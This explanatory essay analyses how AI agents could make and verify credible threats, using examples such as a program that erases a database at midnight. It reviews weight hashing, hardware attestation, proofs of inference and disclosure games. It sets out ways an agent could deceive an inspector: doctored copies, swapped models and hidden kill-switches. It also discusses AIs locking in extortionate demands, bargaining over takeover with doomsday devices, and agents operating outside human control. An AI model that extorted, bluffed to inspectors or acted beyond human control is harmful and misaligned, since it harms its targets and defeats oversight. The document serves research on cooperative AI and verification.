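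A short program is easier to fool than a language model with tools. The program sees only the inputs that the tester supplies, while the model might detect that the database is too small, that the emails have no history or that the payment account does not exist. Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier work on models that are aware of being evaluated. A tester could make the imitation more convincing by using real records, but would then have to trust the copy with them.

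Even a copy that doesn't detect the test may behave differently from the original if the original has access to something the tester does not. Suppose the target runs the claimant's midnight program 1,000 times on a fake database and never pays. The program will erase the database every time, whether or not the claimant's firm still has the key, because the target has no key to sign a message that would stop it.

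## How could one side know that what it inspects is what will act?

A bluffer could give the target a doctored copy that looks committed, while the real agent, which can back down, handles the dispute. When Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggested in an online post that AGIs could let each other inspect copies of themselves, a reader asked how anyone would know that a copy was genuine. One of the three conceded that their case for optimism could be overstated, and knew of no work on program games that explained how an agent could get enough evidence that it had the other agent's actual code.

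Another reader suggested examining the code and weights on the device the agent was communicating from. That would rule out a fake file, but the same reader pointed out that the device might be running a modified copy. The original could be elsewhere, perhaps offline until some trigger or date.

Before the target in the database example can rely on an inspection, four claims have to be true:

1. The model it inspected is the one that is running.
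2. That model controls the means of carrying out the threat, here the power to erase the database.
3. No other copy and no person can countermand it.
4. All this will still be true at midnight.

The target should give in if the chance that the commitment is real is above 25 percent. But the commitment is real only if all four claims are true. If each claim has a 70 percent chance of being true when the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is only 24 percent, and the target should refuse.

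### Fingerprints of weights

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a public formula produces from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The target can therefore compare the fingerprint of the weights it inspected with that of the weights on the claimant's machine. It needs to do the same for the agent's instructions, memory and code.

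The second fingerprint is the weak point, because a bluffer's machine can report the right number while running something else. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same objection to signed receipts from AI providers, which come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

Watching how the agent behaves doesn't solve the problem either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines whether customers who pay for one language model can tell if they are getting a cheaper one. It concludes that no software-based method reliably catches a determined cheat, and that statistical tests become much weaker if the provider swaps models at random. A bluffer would need to swap in a different agent only once, after the target refused its demand.

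### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some chips can report what they are running in a form that their owner can't easily fake, a procedure called attestation. The manufacturer gives each chip a signing key that the owner cannot read. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software before running it, and that software computes a fingerprint of the weights as it loads them. The target sends a random number so that the owner can't reuse an old report, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprints. The target checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

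A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties feed secret data into a program that both have read. The target could use it to test the exact copy that will act, without either side seeing the other's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues also expect attackers could defeat current versions.

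Size is one limitation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of AI verification researchers, reports that current confidential computing typically does not suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also calls it impractical to run all of a large model's work inside trusted hardware, because memory is limited and the work runs more slowly. The claimant's midnight program is only a few lines long and would fit easily, which gives a committed agent another reason to put its threat in a simple mechanism.

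Physical access is a more serious limitation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, disclosed in 2025, that extract secrets from trusted hardware if the attacker has physical access to the machine. Removing the underlying weakness requires a change to the processor. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centers resist such attacks better. This helps a customer who is worried about intruders, but in a dispute over a threat, the claimant may employ the guards and so have access to the machine. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large models, assumes that the processor and the Nvidia AI chip work as described, and excludes physical attacks from its scope.

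### Proofs that an output came from a model

A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its secret weights, much like a fingerprint of them. It then runs the model on a message and produces a proof that the output follows from that message and those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. But Gong, Liu and Li (2026) emphasize in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that the proof ties the output only to the weights the provider committed to. They show that a provider can advertise a large model, do the computation of a much smaller one, and still produce valid proofs. A target would have to establish separately that the committed weights are the ones it inspected.

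These proofs have been too slow for large models, but they are getting faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but timed only some of its components. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a model with 70 billion parameters by proving a sample of its layers.

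| Source | Parameters | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | 388 seconds to prove, 2.4 seconds to check |
| Wang | 671 billion | About 57 hours to prove one matrix multiplication, without specialized AI chips |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | One completed run |
| Song | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds to prove a random sample of the work |

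*Sable* (2026) compares proof systems by the time they take per parameter and per token (a word or part of one). zkLLM takes about 30 trillionths of a second. FlashProve, a newer system, takes 0.56 trillionths, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token, though some of the improvement comes from better hardware. At that rate, a proof for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 56 seconds for a text of 1,000 tokens, and a target could wait that long. According to Song, FlashProve still takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read its input.

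Checking only part of the calculation takes less work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that records a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along one path through the network. But methods designed to catch overcharging may miss what matters in a dispute. At its default settings, Song's system may accept an answer even if the provider has substituted just under half of the tokens. Lowering the limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and the system would still not reliably catch a single changed word in a long answer. That word could determine whether an agent erases the database or backs down.

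Song also states that a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which machine performed it. A bluffer could run the inspected model on a spare computer, prove that the model responds to a refusal by ordering the erasure, and leave different software in charge of the database.

The target could also have the model's work repeated. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that makes its outputs exactly repeatable. Customers accept results by default, but anyone can challenge one, and the operator pays a penalty if a rerun gives a different answer. This adds little overhead to ordinary use. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that some methods of this kind, which compare a model's internal activity with a rerun, show that the text is consistent with the model but not that the model produced it. The penalty also comes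 after the event, so for a target deciding whether to pay, it works like the deposit in the bluffing game.

### Who controls the database?

A target that knows which model is running must also know what the model can do. One experiment tried to give an AI agent, TEE_HEE, sole control of something valuable. TEE_HEE, which Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates to October 29, 2024, has its own X account and can send and receive cryptocurrency. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* presents TEE_HEE as a way to prove that no human is directing an agent after setup, and says the central technique is provably exclusive ownership. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) describe a wider group of agents that have their own wallets and social media accounts and are supposedly "free from human control".

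Exclusive control is easiest to show for a new key. If a program inside trusted hardware generates the key and contains no instruction to reveal it, attestation of the program is good evidence that nobody else has the key. Control of a cryptocurrency account depends on such a key. Control of the database is harder to show because people had access to it before the agent existed. The agent could change the password and keep the new one inside the trusted hardware. The target could then ask it to delete a test record, which would show that the agent has access, but an administrator might still be able to revoke that access or disconnect the disks at 11:55.

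### Giving the agent to a third party

A host that both firms trust could establish the first two claims without special chips or proofs. It would take the weights from the claimant, check that their fingerprint matches the copy the target inspected, load them, and give the agent the only password to the database. Neither firm could then change anything. This would cost little more than running the agent normally.

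However, someone might persuade the host to stop the agent, as with the third party in Schelling's house sale. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues list strategic behavior by mediators among the limitations of existing commitment mechanisms. They recommend research on devices that use cryptography to avoid depending on a single mediator. Some such devices already operate on blockchains, with large sums at stake.

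Suppose three hosts each run the midnight process, any one of them can erase the database, and each has a 20 percent chance of stopping if the claimant asks. If they decide independently, the chance that all three stop is 0.8 percent. If all three would obey the same court order, the chance could be much closer to 20 percent. Using more hosts also makes an accidental erasure more likely, since one faulty machine is enough to cause it.

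Baker and colleagues propose something similar for rival states, using small computing clusters whose physical security both sides can confirm. They say these clusters still need to be built.

### Why the absence of a way out is hard to prove

Reading the claimant's code could not show whether anyone still had the signing key, and neither could attestation or proofs of inference. Two claimants could have identical programs, attestations and proofs even if a director at one of the firms kept a second password in a drawer, and faster proofs and more secure chips would not reveal the password.

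A committed agent can remove some of the ways its threat could be called off. If its program accepts no messages, nobody can cancel the threat by sending one, and attestation can show that this program is running. But someone could still switch off the machine, and *PAL*M* excludes physical attacks and attacks that only stop a service. Excluding interruptions is reasonable for a customer, who would notice one and wouldn't get a false answer from it. It is a problem for the target of a threat, because a claimant that can switch off the machine just before the deadline could be bluffing.

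The chip manufacturer may also be able to intervene. Baker and colleagues explain that in typical designs, the manufacturer decides which basic software a chip will accept. They think it may be possible to transfer this authority to a verifier that both sides choose, but that verifier could then approve a change to the software.

States trying to verify international AI agreements face the same problem on a larger scale. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking a state's declared uses of AI chips from checking that it has no undeclared uses. Attestation and repeated calculations help with declared uses. To find undeclared uses, they suggest also counting chips, comparing reported activity with measurements such as power consumption, interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers and using national intelligence agencies. They propose six largely independent layers of verification and think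 states could eventually become confident in the results, though the technical layers need much more research.

That confidence depends on scale. Their proposals concern thousands of AI chips running for months, which take up space, use a lot of electricity and involve many employees, whereas a password fits on a slip of paper and only one person needs to know it. Even at a large site, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation. Among methods for finding undeclared activity, those that rely on people seem to suit the two firms best. For example, the target could offer a reward to any employee of the claimant who reveals a way to stop the process. If nobody came forward, that would be some evidence that no such way existed, but weak evidence if only one person would know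 of it.

Another proposal from the workshop uses proofs that a device has erased its memory. In one version, the verifier fills the memory with random data, then asks questions that the device can answer only if it has kept all the data, which leaves no room for anything else. This could show that a particular machine no longer holds the claimant's key, but not that the firm never copied the key to another machine.

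Baker and colleagues note that a party with something to hide will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect, so the weakest check determines how well the system works. In the bluffing game, suppose inspection exposes 99 percent of bluffers that run a different model, but only 20 percent of those that run the right one and keep a hidden way to stop it. Bluffers will choose the second method, so breakdowns fall only from 6.7 to 5.8 per 100 encounters, and a perfect check on the model would not reduce them further.

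The target can't solve this by demanding proof that an agent has no way out of its commitment. Even committed agents can't provide that proof, so the target would mistake them for bluffers.

### From the inspection to the deadline

A chip's signed attestation describes a machine at the moment of signing. The target can request a new attestation every minute, but it has to pay before midnight to save the database, so even the latest one it can act on describes the machine before midnight. The target has to infer that the machine won't change in the time that remains.

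An agent's design can make it safer to infer that the code inspected is the code that will act. The blog post *Freysa* describes an agent in trusted hardware whose code a committee can replace, but only during scheduled transitions. Between transitions, the agent has exclusive control. The committee therefore could not use an update to withdraw a threat that fell due before the next transition. It could replace the code before a later threat fell due, so the target of that threat would have to predict what the committee would do.

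*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips whose firmware restricts them to approved functions and has a safeguard against reverting to an earlier version. It also discusses chips that run a task only if a verifier has signed it, which it estimates are two to five years away. Such chips could prevent the claimant from loading a new program that cancels the threat. But if the midnight process needed a signature to run, the verifier could stop the erasure by refusing to sign.

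The risk grows with time. If there is a 2 percent chance each month that somebody finds a way to undo a commitment, the commitment has a 78 percent chance of lasting a year. A change in the law, the sale of the hosting company, or a new hardware weakness like those disclosed in 2025 could provide a way. Evidence that a threat is irrevocable is therefore more convincing if the threat falls due tonight rather than next year.

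### Would more capable agents solve the problem?

The author who conceded that the case for optimism could be overstated explained that the post was optimistic because it assumed AGIs might overcome the practical difficulties in ways people can't anticipate. This author still found that plausible, but thought AGIs might equally find unexpected ways to deceive one another, and did not know whether greater capability would help more with overcoming the difficulties or with deception.

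Greater capability should help most with the first of the four claims. Better algorithms and chips would make proofs of inference easier to produce, and the workshop's participants expected real-time proofs for the most advanced models to become increasingly plausible in the coming years. Adam Chlipala, a speaker there, argued that easier formal verification could play a major role in removing flaws from software and hardware. Intelligence helps a deceiver less here, because even a very capable agent can't forge a signature without the key if the cryptography is sound and the hardware protects the key.

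With the third claim, capability gives the deceiver more of an advantage. A bluffer has to hide only one password or one dormant copy, while the target has to rule out every place one could be. A more capable target could search more places and draw better conclusions from what it found. But if the two claimants with identical programs gave it exactly the same evidence, it could not tell which one had the password in a drawer, however intelligent it was.

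Very capable agents might do better to build a new machine together in advance than to inspect each other's existing systems. They could watch each other load the software, then seal the machine in a place that neither controls. This would settle the first claim and remove many of the hidden ways out that an older system might have. But it takes time and the cooperation of both sides, and the target has little reason to help build a machine meant to threaten it.

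## Would agents choose to reveal themselves, and would conflict fall?

Suppose the practical obstacles are gone, and an agent can show an opponent how resolved it is with evidence that nobody can fake. The agent can still withhold this evidence, so what opponents learn depends on which agents choose to disclose.

### Why silence can give an agent away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, nearly everyone will disclose their private information. Their argument is called unravelling. In a simple example, three equally common kinds of claimant would carry out a threat with probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 percent. Carrying it out would cost the target 100, and targets pay each claimant exactly what they expect to lose by refusing.

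If nobody discloses, every claimant gets the average of 50. A 90 percent claimant can get 90 by proving that it is one, so it discloses. The average among those still silent is then only 30, so the 50 percent claimants disclose too. Only the least resolved claimants are still silent after that, so others can identify them by their silence.

| Who discloses | What targets pay a silent claimant | Who would gain by disclosing |
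|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | The 90% and 50% claimants could do no worse, and the 90% claimants gain 40 |
| The 90% claimants | 30 | The 50% claimants, by 20 |
| The 90% and 50% claimants | 10 | Nobody |

In the bluffing game, unravelling would end breakdown. Every committed agent would prove its commitment and collect 40, and targets would refuse any threat made without proof. Committed agents have a strong reason to disclose because they lose 26.7 on average without proof.

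Agents that can still back down may have no such reason to reveal themselves. In the earlier example, A demands a share of a prize and B has a private cost of war between 0 and 0.4. If an ordinary B reveals its cost, A demands 0.5 plus that cost, which leaves B no better off than fighting would. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies disclosure by agents that don't favor full information, and finds a wide range of possible equilibrium outcomes. In some of them, the agent with the evidence is worse off than if it couldn't disclose it.

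The example with A and B has outcomes of both kinds. If A assumes that a silent B has the highest possible cost, it demands 0.9 from every silent B. A B with a cost of 0.3 then gets 0.2, whether it discloses or fights, compared with 0.35 when disclosure was impossible. In another equilibrium, only B's with costs below 0.15 disclose. They would otherwise have fought, and settling gives them the same payoff. A demands 0.65 from the silent B's, and they all accept. War disappears even though more than three-fifths of B's stay silent, and A's average payoff rises from 0.556 to 0.622. This peace is fragile, because the B's that disclose gain nothing by doing so and would stop if disclosing lowered their payoff at all.

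### When agents stay silent

A claimant that wants its resolve known may still stay silent if proving it would reduce its payoff too much. In the example with three kinds of claimant, if proof reduces the payoff by 30, the most resolved still disclose, because they keep 60 instead of the 50 they would get by staying silent. The middle group would keep 20 by disclosing and gets 30 by staying silent, so unravelling stops there. If proof reduces the payoff by 45, nobody discloses.

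Unravelling also fails if opponents can't tell whether a silent agent was able to disclose. Suppose half of the committed agents in the bluffing game run on hardware that cannot produce the proof. Targets can no longer assume that an unproven threat is a bluff. Out of every 100 agents, 5 are committed but unable to prove it and 7.5 bluff, so 40 percent of unproven threats are real. Targets call two-thirds of unproven threats, and breakdown occurs in 3.3 percent of encounters, half the original rate.

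Agents may also stay silent when disclosure is free and everyone knows it is possible. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, discuss an example by Kovenock and others in which two firms bid for a good and both pay their bids, even the loser. Each firm privately values the good at between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its valuation, and the two bids together average half of what the good is worth to the winner. If both valuations were known and the firm with the lower one stood aside, each firm's average payoff could rise from 1/6 to nearly 1/3. But a firm that only had to state its valuation would exaggerate it.

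A result by Hagenbach and others helps to explain when agents can keep secrets. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each type of agent to every type it would like to be mistaken for. If the arrows never form a loop, full unravelling is guaranteed. In the example with three kinds of claimant, there is no loop because all the arrows point towards greater resolve. A loop can form when an agent has something to hide, such as the location of a weak point. A country that is weak in the north would like its enemy to think it is weak in the south, and vice versa, so the arrows between these two types form a loop.

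### The country with a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton build their main example around such a secret. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 can't observe whether country 2 is strong or weak, or which of two places contains country 2's weak point. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it doesn't attack while it has to guess. Country 2 can admit inspectors who will verify its strength, but they will also discover the weak point.

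Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong country 2 therefore gets 0.5 from war and a weak one gets 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.5, both accept. If it offers 0.2, only the weak one accepts. The cheaper offer is better for country 1 as long as the probability q that country 2 is strong satisfies

q < (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6

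If q is 0.4, country 1 averages 0.6 from offering 0.2 and 0.5 from offering 0.5, so it makes the low offer, and war follows 40 percent of the time.

A strong country 2 could prevent the war by admitting inspectors, since country 1 would then offer it 0.5. But country 1 would also attack the weak point the inspectors reveal. If that attack lowers country 2's payoff by 0.15, disclosure leaves it with 0.35, and it prefers to fight and get 0.5. So war can occur even though country 2 could prove everything country 1 wants to know.

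If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, the usual unravelling would resume. In the database example, the claimant would like to prove that the midnight process can't be stopped, but without showing the target's engineers where it runs. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect similar difficulties with AI systems whose code or weights don't separate cleanly into parts, because an agent that shares everything may expose something an opponent can exploit.

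### Disclosure with conditions attached

Their solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals a fact only if the other side is bound to use it in an agreed way. Each agent submits a commitment device, a binding rule that determines what the agent discloses and does, and that can take the other agents' devices into account. Country 2's device could admit the inspectors only if country 1's device binds country 1 to leave the weak point alone and offer 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one. A strong country 2 would then get 0.6 without a war.

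DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach an outcome in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives each agent, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could get if the others did their best to punish it. A very wide range of outcomes meets these conditions, including efficient ones in which nobody fights.

The proof starts with devices that all specify the same target outcome. If every agent submits the agreed device, they all disclose their information and carry out the agreed plan. If one agent submits anything else, the others share their information only among themselves and punish that agent. By assumption, the punished agent can get no more than the agreed outcome would have given it, so it has no reason to submit a different device. The others must keep their information from it because a punishment may work only while the punished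 agent is uncertain. For example, if country 1 already knew the weak point, it could attack it despite the punishment.

An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covers agents who can use commitment devices but can't verifiably disclose their private information. It has to exclude outcomes that would tempt an agent to lie. The agreement between the two countries is one such outcome, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.6 instead of 0.3. Inspection makes this lie impossible, so DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need to exclude the agreement.

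The theorem makes strong assumptions. The devices must bind the agents, and each device must be able to read the others without an endless regress. Agents must be able to prove their private information exactly. They also need the same initial beliefs about how likely each type is, and a shared source of random numbers if the agreed plan involves chance. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present-day institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment ability this requires, and they present the result as an ideal.

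Agents must also agree on which outcome to aim for. With the numbers above, country 1 averages 0.58 under the agreement, slightly less than the 0.6 it gets by making the low offer and risking war. It would prefer an agreement that gives a strong country 2 only 0.55 and a weak one 0.2, which would earn it 0.66. Both agreements satisfy the theorem. If each country submits a device built for the agreement it prefers, the devices won't match, and the countries will punish each other. The theorem also applies only to agents that are still free to choose their devices. Peace is not feasible between two agents already bound to incompatible demands.

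DiGiovanni and Clifton relax the need for identical devices by using programs that simulate one another, as in the program games described earlier. Each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A player who cheats can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. This limit is 2 percent of the largest payoff if ε is 1 percent, and 10.8 percent if ε is 5 percent.

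Sharing a program can reveal the private information an agent wants to withhold. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what the devices decided. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that a device had refused to disclose. Each side would still have to verify that the other had supplied a true copy.

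### Does proof reduce the damage?

If committed agents can prove their commitments, targets stop mistaking real threats for bluffs. But threats also become more profitable, so more agents may want to commit. The bluffing game shows both effects if agents can choose whether to commit. Suppose that developers have committed 10 agents in 100, and that each of the other 90 can commit itself, bluff or make no threat. One target in ten cannot pay, and agents don't know which.

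Without proof, the 90 agents have no reason to bind themselves, and breakdown stays at 6.7 percent. If proof is always possible, an agent that binds itself collects 40 from nine targets in ten and loses 60 on the tenth, for an average gain of 30. All 90 therefore bind themselves, and breakdown rises to 10 percent. Targets' average loss rises more steeply, from 10 to 46, because the share of agents making threats rises from a quarter to all.

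Proof does reduce breakdown when fewer targets are unable to pay. If one in twenty cannot pay, breakdown falls to 5 percent, and if every target can pay, it falls to zero. Even then, each target loses 40 instead of 10, so conflict can fall while extortion rises.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warn that partial gains in credibility can increase losses from conflict. The same game shows one way this could happen. Suppose a committed agent can prove its commitment only some of the time and doesn't know beforehand whether it will succeed. One target in ten still cannot pay.

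| Share of real commitments that agents can prove | Committed agents per 100 | Breakdowns per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 10 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 57 | 17.1 |
| 60% | 63 | 11.3 |
| 80% | 77 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 100 | 10 |

Better proof reduces breakdown at first, because the number of committed agents stays the same and targets recognize more of them. Once agents can prove just under 50 percent of their commitments, committing becomes worthwhile, and breakdown jumps. When they can prove half, targets refuse half of all unproven threats. A committed agent gains 30 on average with proof and loses 10 without it, so it averages 10 overall. A bluffer also averages 10, because it gains 40 half the time and loses 20 otherwise. So every agent makes a threat, 57 of them are committed, and about 29 of those cannot prove it. Half of these 29 end up in a conflict,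 as do a tenth of the committed agents with proof.

The jump depends on some targets being unable to pay. If all of them could pay, breakdown would vanish once agents could prove more than 40 percent of their commitments. A target that could prove it was unable to pay would also discourage threats, provided that agents checked for this proof before committing themselves. Every target would then have a reason to make itself unable to pay and to prove it early.

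### When better information hurts the side that has it

Unravelling can harm the side that discloses. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI adviser that wants to help a defender against an attacker. In one of their games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which. The table gives the payoffs.

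| What the attacker does | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| Does not attack | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker does best with a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If the adviser knows the defender's strength and can publish proof of it, the adviser always does so when the defender is strong, because this prevents any attack. The attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, for an average of −3.5. The attacker's average rises only from 1.5 to 2.5, so the two sides together are also worse off.

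The defender would be better off if the adviser could bind itself to say nothing. The adviser can't, and it does better by speaking whenever the defender is strong. Mattsson and colleagues also give a game in which the adviser informs the defender privately. The defender can guess which of two states is true or decline to guess. Without advice, the defender declines, the attacker responds in a way that suits the defender, and the defender's payoff is 3. With advice, the defender guesses correctly, but the attacker expects this and changes its choice, which reduces the defender's payoff to 2. These games show only that such harm is possible, since Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to produce it. Neither game involves a committed agent, but a population of agents that can prove their resolve resembles the first game, because when resolved agents offer proof, everyone else is revealed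 to lack resolve.

### Two demands for 60 percent

Agents can also come into conflict because proof of commitment arrives too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs are bargaining over a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Verification takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. Each will then receive perfect proof that the other is committed only after it can no longer change its own demand.

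Faster verification probably wouldn't help much, because an AI that expects a commitment race will lock in its demand as early as it can. If both AIs act at the first opportunity, even a one-second delay in verification is too long. Faster verification would help if the timing were random. If each AI locked in its demand at a random moment in the same day, the second would do so before verification of the first was complete about 8 percent of the time if verification took an hour, and less than 1 percent of the time if it took six minutes.

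A possible remedy is for each AI to demand 60 percent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would be enough, because an AI might prefer to keep its demand unconditional for fear that an opponent who knew about the exception would demand more.

### Making conflict less costly

The Center's agenda is mainly about safe Pareto improvements, which leave all the agents better off whatever their original strategies were. Usually the agents make conflict less damaging but commit to bargaining as if the damage were unchanged. They don't have to agree on what is fair or lower their demands.

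One kind is a surrogate goal. In the database example, the target's firm could design its agent to treat the deletion of a certain empty file as slightly worse than losing the database. The claimant could then threaten to delete the file and expect the same concessions, without risking the $150,000 that erasing the database would cost the claimant's firm. The target might still mistake a real threat for a bluff and refuse to concede, but then only an empty file would be lost.

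In another kind, simulated conflict, agents that fail to agree accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center describes a more limited version for two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50 percent and the other 80 percent, and if they fail to agree, one will trigger a doomsday device. Each could instead submit a program that keeps its original demand but also proposes a milder outcome in case bargaining fails. If both programs propose the same milder outcome, they accept it. Here, that outcome is that both AIs still try to take over, but without doomsday devices. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls these renegotiation programs and shows that they can implement any such improvement. If an opponent won't renegotiate to the same outcome, the program follows its original plan.

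However, making conflict less costly tempts agents to bargain harder. Suppose that A and B in the earlier example replace war with a simulation that costs nothing and gives each an even chance of the prize. If A keeps demanding 0.65 and B accepts or refuses as it would if refusal meant a real war, A's average payoff rises from 0.556 to 0.594, and the B's that fight also gain. But A could now get an average of 0.6 by demanding 0.7, which would raise the rate of simulated wars from 37.5 to 50 percent and leave the B's that accept with only 0.3. B is also tempted to bargain harder. If its cost of war is 0.3, it would accept a demand for 0.65 to avoid a real war, but it would refuse if that led only to a simulation, which would give it 0.5 on average.

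Each side therefore wants proof that the other would have made the same choices without the improvement. The Center calls one version of this condition participation independence, which holds when an agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart had refused to take part. A stricter version requires the demands to match what the agent would have demanded if it had known about the refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50 percent if it had known that the counterpart would refuse, meets only the first condition. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter one is necessary.

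This requires a demanding kind of transparency, because to verify participation independence, an opponent needs to know what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. A short program can contain its original plan in a separate block of code that an opponent can read. An agent whose plan is implicit in its weights would be much harder to check. The Center hopes that surrogate goals might require less transparency, because the opponent might need to verify only that the agent has the new goal and full authority to bargain.

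Agents could also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute in a milder form. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives conditions under which each agent would prefer to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the 60 percent example, each AI would get the equivalent of at least 40 percent. The conditions include that agents commit simultaneously, can verify precisely what each would have done otherwise, and believe that opponents who refuse to take part won't bargain harder in response. The Center is still investigating how far these conditions can be relaxed.

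It predicts that advanced AIs will use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that the AIs or their developers could accidentally rule these improvements out. For instance, if a developer forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human could be reached. Timing may matter too, since surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. Before starting the midnight process, the claimant could have agreed to threaten an empty file instead, but it could not switch once the process was running.
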